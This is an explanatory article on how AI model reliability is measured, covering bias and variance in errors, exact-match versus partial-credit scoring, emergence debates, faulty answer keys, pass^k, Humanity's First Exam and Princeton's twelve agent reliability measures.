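Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These questions also tended to be harder. In the two-option example, variance's share of the error falls as p rises, so more mistakes alone would not explain the larger share. The result therefore suggests that a model's few errors on easy questions come largely from ones it gets wrong almost every time, while its errors on hard questions are spread over many that it gets right in some runs and wrong in others.

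To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, the researchers split the runs of each question into those with longer and those with shorter reasoning than usual. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer runs. The same happened in the software tasks when an agent took more actions than usual. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, and in most models it slightly reduced variance's share.

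The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. The larger models were more accurate on both. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

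In theory, averaging the answers from E runs reduces variance to 1/E of its original value and leaves bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this for o4-mini with up to 32 runs. Averaging suits questions better than actions, because an agent can't always undo an action such as deleting a file.

### What the critics dispute

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects to the "Hot Mess" paper's original use of "incoherence" to mean variance's share of error. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused or ineffective. Under the paper's definition, a model could be highly incoherent while almost never making errors, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that in most of the results on model size, errors became more consistent or stayed equally consistent as models grew, and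 that none of these results supports conclusions about superintelligent systems.

These are fair criticisms of how the researchers presented the work. They replied that the term had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" and describes the effect of size as dependent on the experiment. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, responded to another part of the criticism by saying that AI companies are working hard to reduce their systems' overall error rate, but that this is different from working on how the remaining errors divide between bias and variance.

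The finding about longer reasoning has held up better, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) accepts the correlation but explains it differently. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a long one can support more. Answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. Comparing long and short runs of the same question does not rule this out.

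A third critique, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026), argues that the measure combines three kinds of failure that need different remedies. An agent may lose track of information it received early on, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the relevant information and still choose badly. The post predicts that the first kind accounts for most of the effect in long tasks. It gives no data to support this but proposes a simple test: repeating the relevant information just before the agent acts to see whether the error disappears.

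## How to score an answer that is almost right

Suppose a model has to decode a message that reads "The boat will now leave the bay at seven", and it writes "not" in place of "now". Only one of the 40 characters, counting spaces, is wrong, but the message has the opposite meaning. Researchers can score this output in several ways:

- Exact match gives it nothing, because it differs from the correct text.
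- Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would correct the output. Here it is 1.
- The character error rate is the edit distance divided by the length of the correct text. Here it is 1/40, or 2.5%.
- Partial credit rewards whatever is right. Counted by words, the output earns 8/9, or 89%.
- Severity-weighted scoring sets a penalty for each error according to the harm it could do. A harbour office might charge 1 point for a wrong word that changes nothing important and 10 for one that keeps a boat in port. This output would cost 10 points.

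Now suppose another model gets "now" right but writes "ship" instead of "boat":

| Score | "not" for "now" | "ship" for "boat" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Edit distance | 1 | 4 |
| Character error rate | 2.5% | 10% |
| Partial credit by word | 89% | 89% |
| Severity penalty | 10 | 1 |

The more dangerous error has the lower character error rate because edit distance ignores meaning. Only the severity penalty reflects what would happen to someone who acted on the message. This penalty also depends most on judgement, since someone has to choose the weights and decide how serious each error is.

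### How exact match magnifies small differences

If each character is right with probability p, independently of the others, a message of L characters is entirely right with probability p^L. For 40 characters at 99% each, that is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%.

| Chance that each character is right | Average wrong characters in 40 | Chance that the whole message is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1.5% |
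| 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 96% |

Going from 95% to 99% removes fewer than two wrong characters per message, yet the share of perfect messages rises fivefold.

Real errors are seldom independent. A model that misreads a cipher's shift will get nearly every letter of that message wrong. When errors cluster like this, more messages are perfect at the same character error rate. The shift-cipher tests in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* show how far the two scores can diverge. In December 2024, GPT-4o encoded and decoded 25 English phrases and 25 nonsense phrases. One prompt let it answer freely, and another required it to give only the answer.

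| Text and shift | Free: exact match | Free: character error rate | Answer only: exact match | Answer only: character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 3 | 82% | 4.3% | 64% | 12.3% |
| English, 6 | 40% | 21.7% | 11% | 44.4% |
| Nonsense, 3 | 16% | 24.1% | 10% | 30.8% |
| Nonsense, 6 | 20% | 25.6% | 0% | 38.9% |

With the free prompt, GPT-4o had similar character error rates on English at a shift of 6 and nonsense at a shift of 3, but it got 40% of the English answers exactly right and only 16% of the nonsense ones. Its errors on English were concentrated in encoding, since it decoded 80% of the phrases perfectly and encoded none of them perfectly. With the answer-only prompt at a shift of 6, nonsense was easier than English by character error rate but harder by exact match, with no answers fully right.

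Exact match also fails to distinguish weak models from each other. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B both scored zero throughout. On English at a shift of 3 with the free prompt, their character error rates were 87% and 72%, so the larger model was somewhat closer. Differences between error rates this high are hard to interpret, because a model may lower its rate just by reproducing the spaces and the length of the text.

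### Sudden jumps in ability

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about how models improve. Researchers had reported that some abilities, which they called emergent, appear suddenly as models grow, with small models scoring near zero and larger ones scoring well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the choice of scoring method.

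They start from the assumption that a model's chance of getting a single token right rises smoothly with its number of parameters, N, which are the values that training adjusts:

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c > 0 and α < 0

For an answer of L tokens, the two kinds of score are then roughly

exact match ≈ p(N)^L

edit distance in tokens ≈ L(1 − p(N))

Edit distance falls steadily as p rises. Exact match on a long answer stays close to zero until p is high, then climbs quickly, even though the model has not changed abruptly.

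Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. By exact match, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear abruptly. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models beat chance by exact match. Earlier tests had been too short to detect such low success rates.

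They then examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of these claims relied on exact match or on a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image classifiers by giving credit only when a classifier labeled every image in a set correctly.

Several replies describe jumps that remain under smoother scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal probability, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. On two multiple-choice tests, models began to improve only once their average error in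 predicting text had fallen below a certain level, and this turning point appeared in both accuracy and the Brier score.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that had learned addition from different random seeds, which control the chance elements of training. It scored each answer by its worst-predicted token, a continuous measure, and the networks still fell into two clusters. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks where continuous scores jump, including modular arithmetic. It also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps on BIG-Bench. They divided the range of scores by a typical step between one model size and the next, and counted a jump only if the result passed a threshold. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 points and a typical step of 10, which gives 8.5. That is below the threshold,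 although the last step looks like a jump.

The formula for independent errors also does not explain how abruptly models' accuracy falls when they count long rows of letters. If a model had the same small chance of a slip at every letter, its accuracy would fall from 80% to 20% over about twice the length at which it reaches 50%. Dai and Fan typically measured this fall over about a tenth of that length, so exact scoring alone cannot have caused it.

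Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported jumps are artefacts of scoring, not that models never improve suddenly, so these findings are compatible with their claim. Whether new abilities appear suddenly was still an open question in October 2026, when *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) described it as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reasonably suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump persists under a different scoring method, prompt and subset of questions, and if researchers can identify a mechanism behind it.

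A jump in exact-match score can matter to users even when it is an artefact of the metric and the underlying skill improved smoothly. Someone who needs a whole message decoded correctly gets little from a model that succeeds 1.5% of the time and a good deal from one that succeeds 67% of the time.

### The case for partial credit and the case against it

Partial credit shows progress that exact match hides, and it helps to separate slips from ignorance. In February 2025 the researchers behind *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* asked DeepSeek-R1 five times to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. The correct answer is "udnler coptzh". Ignoring capitals, the model gave:

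| Attempt | Output | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | udnler copthz | 2 |
| 2 | udnler copszh | 1 |
| 3 | udnelr coptzh | 2 |
| 4 | udnler copthz | 2 |
| 5 | udnelr coptzh | 2 |

The model very likely knows how to use the cipher, even though it scored zero by exact match. Four of its outputs are wrong only because two neighbouring letters are swapped, and taking the most common letter at each position across the outputs gives the correct answer. A developer who saw only the score might try to teach the model the rule, when the problem is in writing out the result.

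Many uses require an exactly correct answer, which is the case for scoring by exact match. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number may go to a stranger, and a password with one wrong character doesn't work. An average character error rate of 1% is a poor guide to how often such a task will succeed.

Exact match also keeps a model from earning much credit for approximate guesses. Suppose a row has 200 letters and a model can only narrow the count to between 191 and 210. If it picks one of these 20 numbers at random, it will be exactly right one time in 20. A rule that accepts any answer within 5% would give it full credit every time.

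Dai and Fan extend this argument to their measure of how far a model can count, which requires exact answers at more than half of the lengths up to the limit. If a guesser has at most a chance q of being right at each length, and q is below one half, the probability of passing at more than half of k lengths is at most

exp(−k · D), where D = ½ ln(1/(2q)) + ½ ln(1/(2(1 − q)))

Even a guesser that has narrowed the count to four values, so that q = 1/4, has less than one chance in 1,000 of appearing to have a capacity of 49. The bound assumes that the guesses are independent. It also doesn't rule out a smaller distortion, since a model that can count up to some length may make a few lucky guesses beyond it and get a slightly higher estimate.

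Researchers can avoid much of this conflict by recording both scores. Exact match shows how often the output is usable, and the size and type of the errors help explain why it fails.

### When a smaller error costs more

Neither score takes account of whether anyone will notice the error. For a system whose output somebody checks, the expected loss per answer from undetected errors is

error rate × share of errors undetected × cost of an undetected error

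Suppose tool A makes errors in 5% of its answers, but most are obvious and checks catch 90% of them. Tool B makes errors in only 1% of its answers, but they are near misses and checks catch only 20%. Over 10,000 answers, 50 of A's 500 errors go undetected (0.5% of answers), compared with 80 of B's 100 (0.8%).

Errors that people catch also take time to fix, so A isn't always the better tool. Over the same 10,000 answers, A produces 430 more caught errors than B and 30 fewer undetected ones. A is therefore better only if an undetected error is more than about 14 times as bad as a caught one. That may well be true for drug doses but probably isn't for draft emails. The detection rates here are invented, and real ones have to come from studies of human reviewers and automatic checks.

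A model's errors are easier to manage if it declines to answer when it doesn't know. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about the rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises. It scored each answer as correct, declined or a confident error. Epstein treats the confident-error rate as the main safety measure, because a product can pass a declined question to a person. Mistral Large answered 59.6% of the questions correctly, declined none and made confident errors on 40.4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered only 54.7% correctly, but it declined 20.4% and made confident errors on 24.8%. Some of this difference may arise because Haiku ran through a different service, with settings that Epstein could not record.

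The harm each error would do is the hardest part of the formula to measure. The first release of AusClinBench classified wrong answers by "severity", but the categories only recorded where each answer came from. Of the 153 wrong answers that Epstein could classify, 66% gave an outdated Australian rule, 22% gave another country's rule and 12% gave something that no rule contains. Nobody has rated how much harm these answers would do. An outdated rule is probably hard to catch, because a doctor may remember it as correct.

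### Right answers in the wrong form

Exact-match scoring works only if it recognises every correct answer. Epstein asked each question twice, once alone and once with the text of the relevant rule. In an early release, the models were marked wrong both times in 168 of 3,042 cases, which looked like failures to apply a rule they had been given. Epstein then read the answers and found that the models had often been right but had written the answer differently from the key. One had written "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", and another had typed a range of numbers with a different kind of dash.

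Epstein rewrote nine of these questions as multiple choice and ran them again. On those nine, the number of cases where a model was wrong both times fell from 107 to 16. Scoring software that ignored capitals, underscores, dashes and opening articles would have fixed only 25 of the 107, because most of the others were paraphrases. But recognising an answer in a list is also easier than producing it, and the results don't show how much of the improvement came from that.

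Lists also make guessing worthwhile, even under exact match. To correct for it, Epstein calculates for each question

adjusted score = (score − chance of guessing right) / (1 − chance of guessing right)

and takes the average. The correction lowers the weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick, from 51.5% to 45.6% and leaves the strongest, GPT-6 Astra Pro, at 92.7%.

An experiment on small models shows more clearly how much a list of options can help. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four open-weight models factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of. Whenever a model answered wrongly, Rana looked at its answers to the same question with four options, shown in four different orders. If the model chose correctly in at least three of the four orders, Rana called the original answer a "near miss". The term usually refers to a wrong answer that resembles the right one,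 but Rana's definition doesn't require any resemblance. For example, a model that names Chile instead of Argentina has made a near miss if it picks Argentina from the list in at least three of the four orders.

By this definition, 60% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B were near misses, as were 54% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B, 52% of those from Gemma 2 9B, and 6% of those from the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. A model that made a new random guess each time would pass about 5% of the time, and one that stuck to a randomly chosen option would pass 25% of the time. The three larger models scored far above both, so they evidently had some knowledge that they did not show when answering the open question. The smallest model's result could be due to guessing.

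Rana also found signs of this knowledge inside the networks. Partway through the network, the right answer typically ranked first or second among the candidates in a near miss and between fourth and eighth in the other wrong answers. The model's confidence in its reply was much less useful for telling the two kinds of error apart, and in two of the four models it was hardly better than chance. Exact-match scoring of the open questions would treat all these errors alike, while multiple-choice scoring would count many of them as successes, even though a user who asks an open question would still get the wrong answer.

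### Wrong answer keys

The answer key may be wrong. One question in AusClinBench asked how long an Aboriginal teenager should receive preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. Epstein had taken the answer from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had changed in 2020. Of the 28 models, 19 gave the current answer and were marked wrong, while eight gave the old answer and were marked right. Epstein corrected the key in October 2026. The effect was small, at 0.7 percentage points per model, but one doctor wrote all the keys and nobody has independently reviewed them.

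Faulty questions and answer keys matter more as models improve, because they cause a growing share of the apparent errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) examined samples from 15 older tests on which leading models already scored highly. Developers had tended to retire such tests once models scored around 90% to 95%, assuming that the remaining errors came from bad questions. To find the bad questions, the researchers gave every question to several models and inspected those that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They call the resulting tests "platinum" benchmarks, meaning that they are clean enough for a perfect score to be possible.

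The assumption that bad questions caused the errors was partly right. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after the cleaning. On GSM8K it fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent errors were real. Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every test. The most accurate, OpenAI's o1, had an average error rate of 0.75%. All these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the rates no longer describe the leading systems. The method would also miss a wrong answer key that every model happened to match.

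With the bad questions removed, Vendrow and colleagues could look for patterns in the remaining errors. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a result that was already a whole number, giving an answer that was off by one. In a typical problem, 4,422 students travel in buses with six seats each. The model correctly calculated 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, then rounded up to 738 because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Since 738 is within 0.2% of the right answer, a score that tolerated errors of 1% would have hidden the pattern.

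## Measuring whether a model is right every time

Even with a clean answer key, accuracy, also called pass@1, describes only a single run. Two other scores describe repeated runs:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task is correct.
- pass^k is the chance that all k runs at a task are correct.

If a model has a chance p of success in each run, and the runs are independent, then

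pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The two scores suit different kinds of work. A programmer with good tests can let a model try ten times and keep a version that passes, so pass@10 is the relevant score. An airline whose agent answers ten customers with the same request needs all ten answers to be right, so it should use pass^10. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

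### Estimating the scores from recorded runs

In practice p is unknown, and a tester has only a record of n runs at each task, of which c were correct. The tester can imagine picking k of these runs at random and ask how often the pick would contain at least one success, or nothing but successes. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. The estimates for one task are

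pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The score for the whole test is the average over its tasks. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and 5 of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the runs include a success.

Raising the observed success rate to the power k, which here gives (5/6)⁴, or 48%, overestimates pass^k on average. This is because a lucky record raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on each of many tasks, so that its true pass^4 is 6.25%. With four runs per task, this shortcut would give an average of 16.6%, while the counting formula would give 6.25%.

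### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose model A has a 90% chance of being right on every task. Model B is always right on 90% of the tasks and always wrong on the rest. Both have an accuracy of 90%, but their other scores differ:

| Number of runs (k) | A, pass@k | A, pass^k | B, pass@k and pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 66% | 90% |
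| 10 | over 99.99% | 35% | 90% |

Another way to separate the models is outcome consistency, a measure from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For T tasks, with p̂_t as the share of successful runs on task t, it is

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ_t (2p̂_t − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if all its runs have the same result and 0 if half of them succeed. Model A scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. Model B scores 1, because the tasks it always fails also contribute (−1)² = 1. The measure rewards agreement between runs whether or not the answers are right, so a model that fails every task every time gets a perfect score.

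B looks more reliable, but it may be useless if nobody knows which tasks it fails. Suppose B gets 100 of a company's 1,000 invoices wrong. Running B again produces the same 100 errors, so the company can find them only by checking all 1,000 invoices, which is the work B was supposed to save. If the company knew that B fails only on invoices in foreign currencies, it could give those to a person and trust B with the other 900.

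The company might even do better with A. If it ran A twice on each invoice, both runs would be right on about 810, only one would be right on 180, and both would be wrong on 10. A person who checked every disagreement would find the errors in those 180, leaving at most 10. This works only if the company can compare the results before acting on them. If each run sends a payment, A makes about 100 wrong payments per pass through the batch, on different invoices each time.

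### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind built a test around pass^k in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variants that have the same logic. The set has 316 prompts that combine text with an image and 228 that are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private so that developers can't train on them.

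The main score, family pass^4, requires a model to answer all four prompts in a family correctly in four runs each, or 16 correct answers in total. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the researchers ran each prompt six times, without web search or code. They seem to have averaged over the possible choices of four runs, since the best score, 92.4%, is not a whole number of the 136 families.

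The top five models had accuracies of 96% to 98% but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures, with 97.8% and 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. The top five all scored 100% on family pass@4, which gives credit for solving a family at least once, so their failures were not due to a complete inability to solve those families.

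If Astra had a 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must have clustered in a small number of families. In this respect Astra is closer to model B than to model A, although even in those families it did not fail in every run.

A low family score can come from variation between runs of one prompt or from differences between the four prompts. Kelly and colleagues help to separate these causes by also computing pass^4 for single prompts, which can be compared with the family score. The family score is closer to what matters to users, who seldom ask exactly the same question twice.

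Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects made up 23%. Some of this concentration reflects the make-up of the test, since 58% of the prompts include images, but image prompts still produced errors at about twice the rate of text prompts. More reasoning before the answer helped much less with images than with text and symbols. This fits the poor results on visual puzzles in mid-2026 and suggests that the models often misread the picture before they start to reason about it.

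### Questions chosen because a model failed them

The researchers deliberately chose questions that were easy for people and on which a model's failure would be embarrassing, so Astra's 92.4% does not mean that it fails on one everyday task in thirteen. They started with social-media posts about elementary errors and a pilot set of 500 prompts, and used these to list 23 separate skills. They then wrote new seed questions, each of which had to test a single skill, be easy to explain, need no expertise, and make a failure look absurd.

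The researchers also ran each candidate seed four times on each of five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and kept it only if at least one of the 20 runs went wrong. The 136 families in the final test come from the 321 seeds that met all the requirements.

If every panel model has the same chance of error in each run, a question with a 10% error rate has an 88% chance of getting through the filter, and one with a 0.1% error rate has a 2% chance. Most ordinary chatbot questions probably resemble the ones the filter removed, so the scores describe how models perform on known weak spots.

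The bias should be smaller for Astra and the other late-2026 models than for the panel, since the researchers selected the questions against older systems. But a new model may share its predecessor's weaknesses, and the panel had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the selection could have put Google's and Anthropic's newer models at a slight disadvantage. Differences between models with similar scores may also be due to chance, because with only 136 families, the margin of error on a score of 92.4% is roughly four or five points in either direction.

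The questions were filtered in the opposite direction for people. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had correctly answered every seed in the final set, which raises the human average. Even so, the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, several points below the best models. This doesn't show that models are better at these tasks, because a bored rater may make slips that a careful person would not. But it does mean that people are not known to reach 100% on family pass^4. Asking them the questions 16 times would not settle whether they can, because they would remember their earlier answers.

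DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes for new everyday questions that current models get wrong, and winning entries may shape later versions of the exam. This keeps the test difficult but will make scores hard to compare across versions. Models could improve in ordinary use even if scores on the latest version did not rise.

### Twelve measures for agents

Humanity's First Exam leaves out agents on purpose, so that the scores reflect the model and not its tools. Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, studied agents. They looked at how engineers assess reliability in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and found four recurring concerns, which they turned into twelve measures:

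| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence indicate when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
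| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet apply to agents. It isn't always clear what counts as a failure, since an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, and nobody can list in advance the websites and requests an agent will encounter. They therefore offer their measures as a practical starting point.

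Outcome consistency compares only results. To compare the steps an agent takes, the researchers measure how similar two runs are in their mix of actions and in the order of those actions. Suppose one run looks up a booking, changes it and sends an email, while another looks it up, sends the email and then changes it. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so their similarity on that measure is 1. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so their similarity in order is only 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. An auditor might care about this difference even if both customers end up with the right flight.

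For resources such as money and time, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean, take the average over the kinds of resource, and calculate

resource consistency = exp(−average of standard deviation / mean)

An agent whose costs have a standard deviation of half their mean would score about 0.61.

Each robustness measure compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones:

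robustness = min(accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, 1)

If rewording the instructions lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, its robustness to rewording is 0.9. An agent that drops from 20% to 18% gets the same score, so this score too should be reported with the accuracy.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits severe violations in 2% of its tasks scores 0.98, as does one that commits minor violations in 8%. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide rare disasters, and they calculate overall reliability as the mean of the other three dimensions.

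### Does the agent know when it will fail?

Model B would be much more useful if it could identify the tasks it gets wrong. The predictability measures test whether an agent can do this. After each task, the researchers ask the agent to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it is that it succeeded. They convert the rating to a number between 0 and 1 and compare it with the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

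Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate. To measure it, they sort the tasks into groups by confidence. If group b has n_b of the N tasks,

calibration = 1 − Σ_b (n_b / N) × |success rate in b − average confidence in b|

Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. The researchers take every possible pair of one successful and one failed task and calculate the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 0.5 is what random ratings would earn. The third measure, based on the Brier score, combines the two:

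Brier measure = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

Here is how model B would score with three different habits of rating its own work, counting a tie as half in the discrimination score:

| B's confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 100% on successes, 0% on failures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% on successes, 50% on failures | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

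In the top row, B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user find its errors. In the bottom row, its confidence is far from its actual success rate, but checking every answer with a confidence below 55% would catch all the errors. The Brier measure still ranks the top row above the bottom one, and Rabanser and colleagues use it alone to represent predictability in their overall score. Someone deciding which answers to check should look at discrimination directly.

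### Reliability rose less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. The models were released between March 2024 and May 2026, and ranged from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The first benchmark was a set of 165 questions from GAIA that may require an agent to browse the web, read files and run code. The second was tau-bench, in which the agent deals with a simulated customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent has to follow the company's rules and use tools to read and alter a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in exactly the right state.

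Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reran the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with tool calls that failed at random 20% of the time, and with changes such as new date formats or renamed fields.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on tau-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, a live dashboard for the project, listed the same findings in late November 2026. It also warns that an agent's scores differ considerably between benchmarks, so a good result on one kind of task is weak evidence of how the agent will do on another.

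Agents' scores varied widely across the dimensions that make up the overall score. Outcome consistency stayed low, and agents often failed to repeat a success. They tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Most handled failing tools and changed formats well. Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start an entirely different search.

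Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. Even on tau-bench, most models' confidence barely helped identify failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than chance. The typical agent was becoming more like B in the top row of the table, whose confidence is a fair guide to how often it fails but a poor guide to when it fails.

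The newest models also had fewer safety violations. The most common violation on tau-bench was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a refund. GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, was the judge, so these results depend on its reliability.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Another possible explanation is that small models fail hard tasks every time, which counts as perfect consistency. The researchers give this explanation for the agents that became more consistent on harder GAIA questions. Comparing models only on tasks that each solves at least once would help show which explanation is right.

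### How firm the Princeton results are

The tau-bench results come from only 26 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues excluded the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Each task is worth nearly four percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between agents mean little. Removing the faulty tasks improved the calibration scores in particular, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. It did not reliably improve consistency or robustness.

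The researchers used one harness per benchmark, and a different harness could produce a different profile. The customer in tau-bench is simulated and the web changes, so some of the variation between runs may not come from the agent.

The researchers set the temperature to zero to remove variation from sampling, leaving only sources such as server load. But developers don't let users set the temperature of reasoning models, which include many of the newer models in the study. These models ran at their default settings and may have kept some random sampling. Part of the slow progress in consistency could therefore come from comparing older models at zero with newer ones at a higher temperature. Reasoning models still scored higher on reliability overall, though they were not clearly more consistent on tau-bench.

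The formula above is from the published version, which corrected a mistake in an earlier preprint's calculation of outcome consistency. Consistency scores quoted from the preprint may not match it. An appendix to the published version still describes a score scaled to the greatest variance possible at a given accuracy, but the corrected formula uses the same scale for every agent, so it does not fully separate consistency from accuracy. An agent with 90% accuracy can't score below 0.64, whereas one with 50% accuracy can score zero.

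Five runs per task also make agents look more consistent than they are. With K runs, the expected score for a task with success rate p is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p) / K

With five runs, model A's score is 0.71 instead of 0.64. For a task that an agent solves half the time, the score is 0.2 instead of 0. The bias is largest for the least consistent agents, so correcting it would lower their already low scores.

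All 15 models are older than GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the study does not show how reliable the leading agents of late 2026 are. Humanity's First Exam covers newer models and also finds a gap between accuracy and repeated success, but it tests them on single questions chosen for their difficulty.

### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

One objection is that reliability needs no measures of its own. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and full confidence in its answers is justified. If developers keep raising accuracy, inconsistency and misplaced confidence should therefore disappear.

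Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true at 100% accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that people will keep designing harder tests as agents improve. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter. If an agent fails on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks, its developers can work on those tasks and its users can avoid them. They can't do either if the agent fails on different tasks in every run.

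The arithmetic of repeated runs supports both sides to some extent. For a given accuracy, pass^4 is lowest when the model has the same success rate on every task, like model A, and highest when it always succeeds or always fails on each one, like model B:

| Accuracy | Lowest possible pass^4 | Highest possible pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 90% |
| 95% | 81% | 95% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

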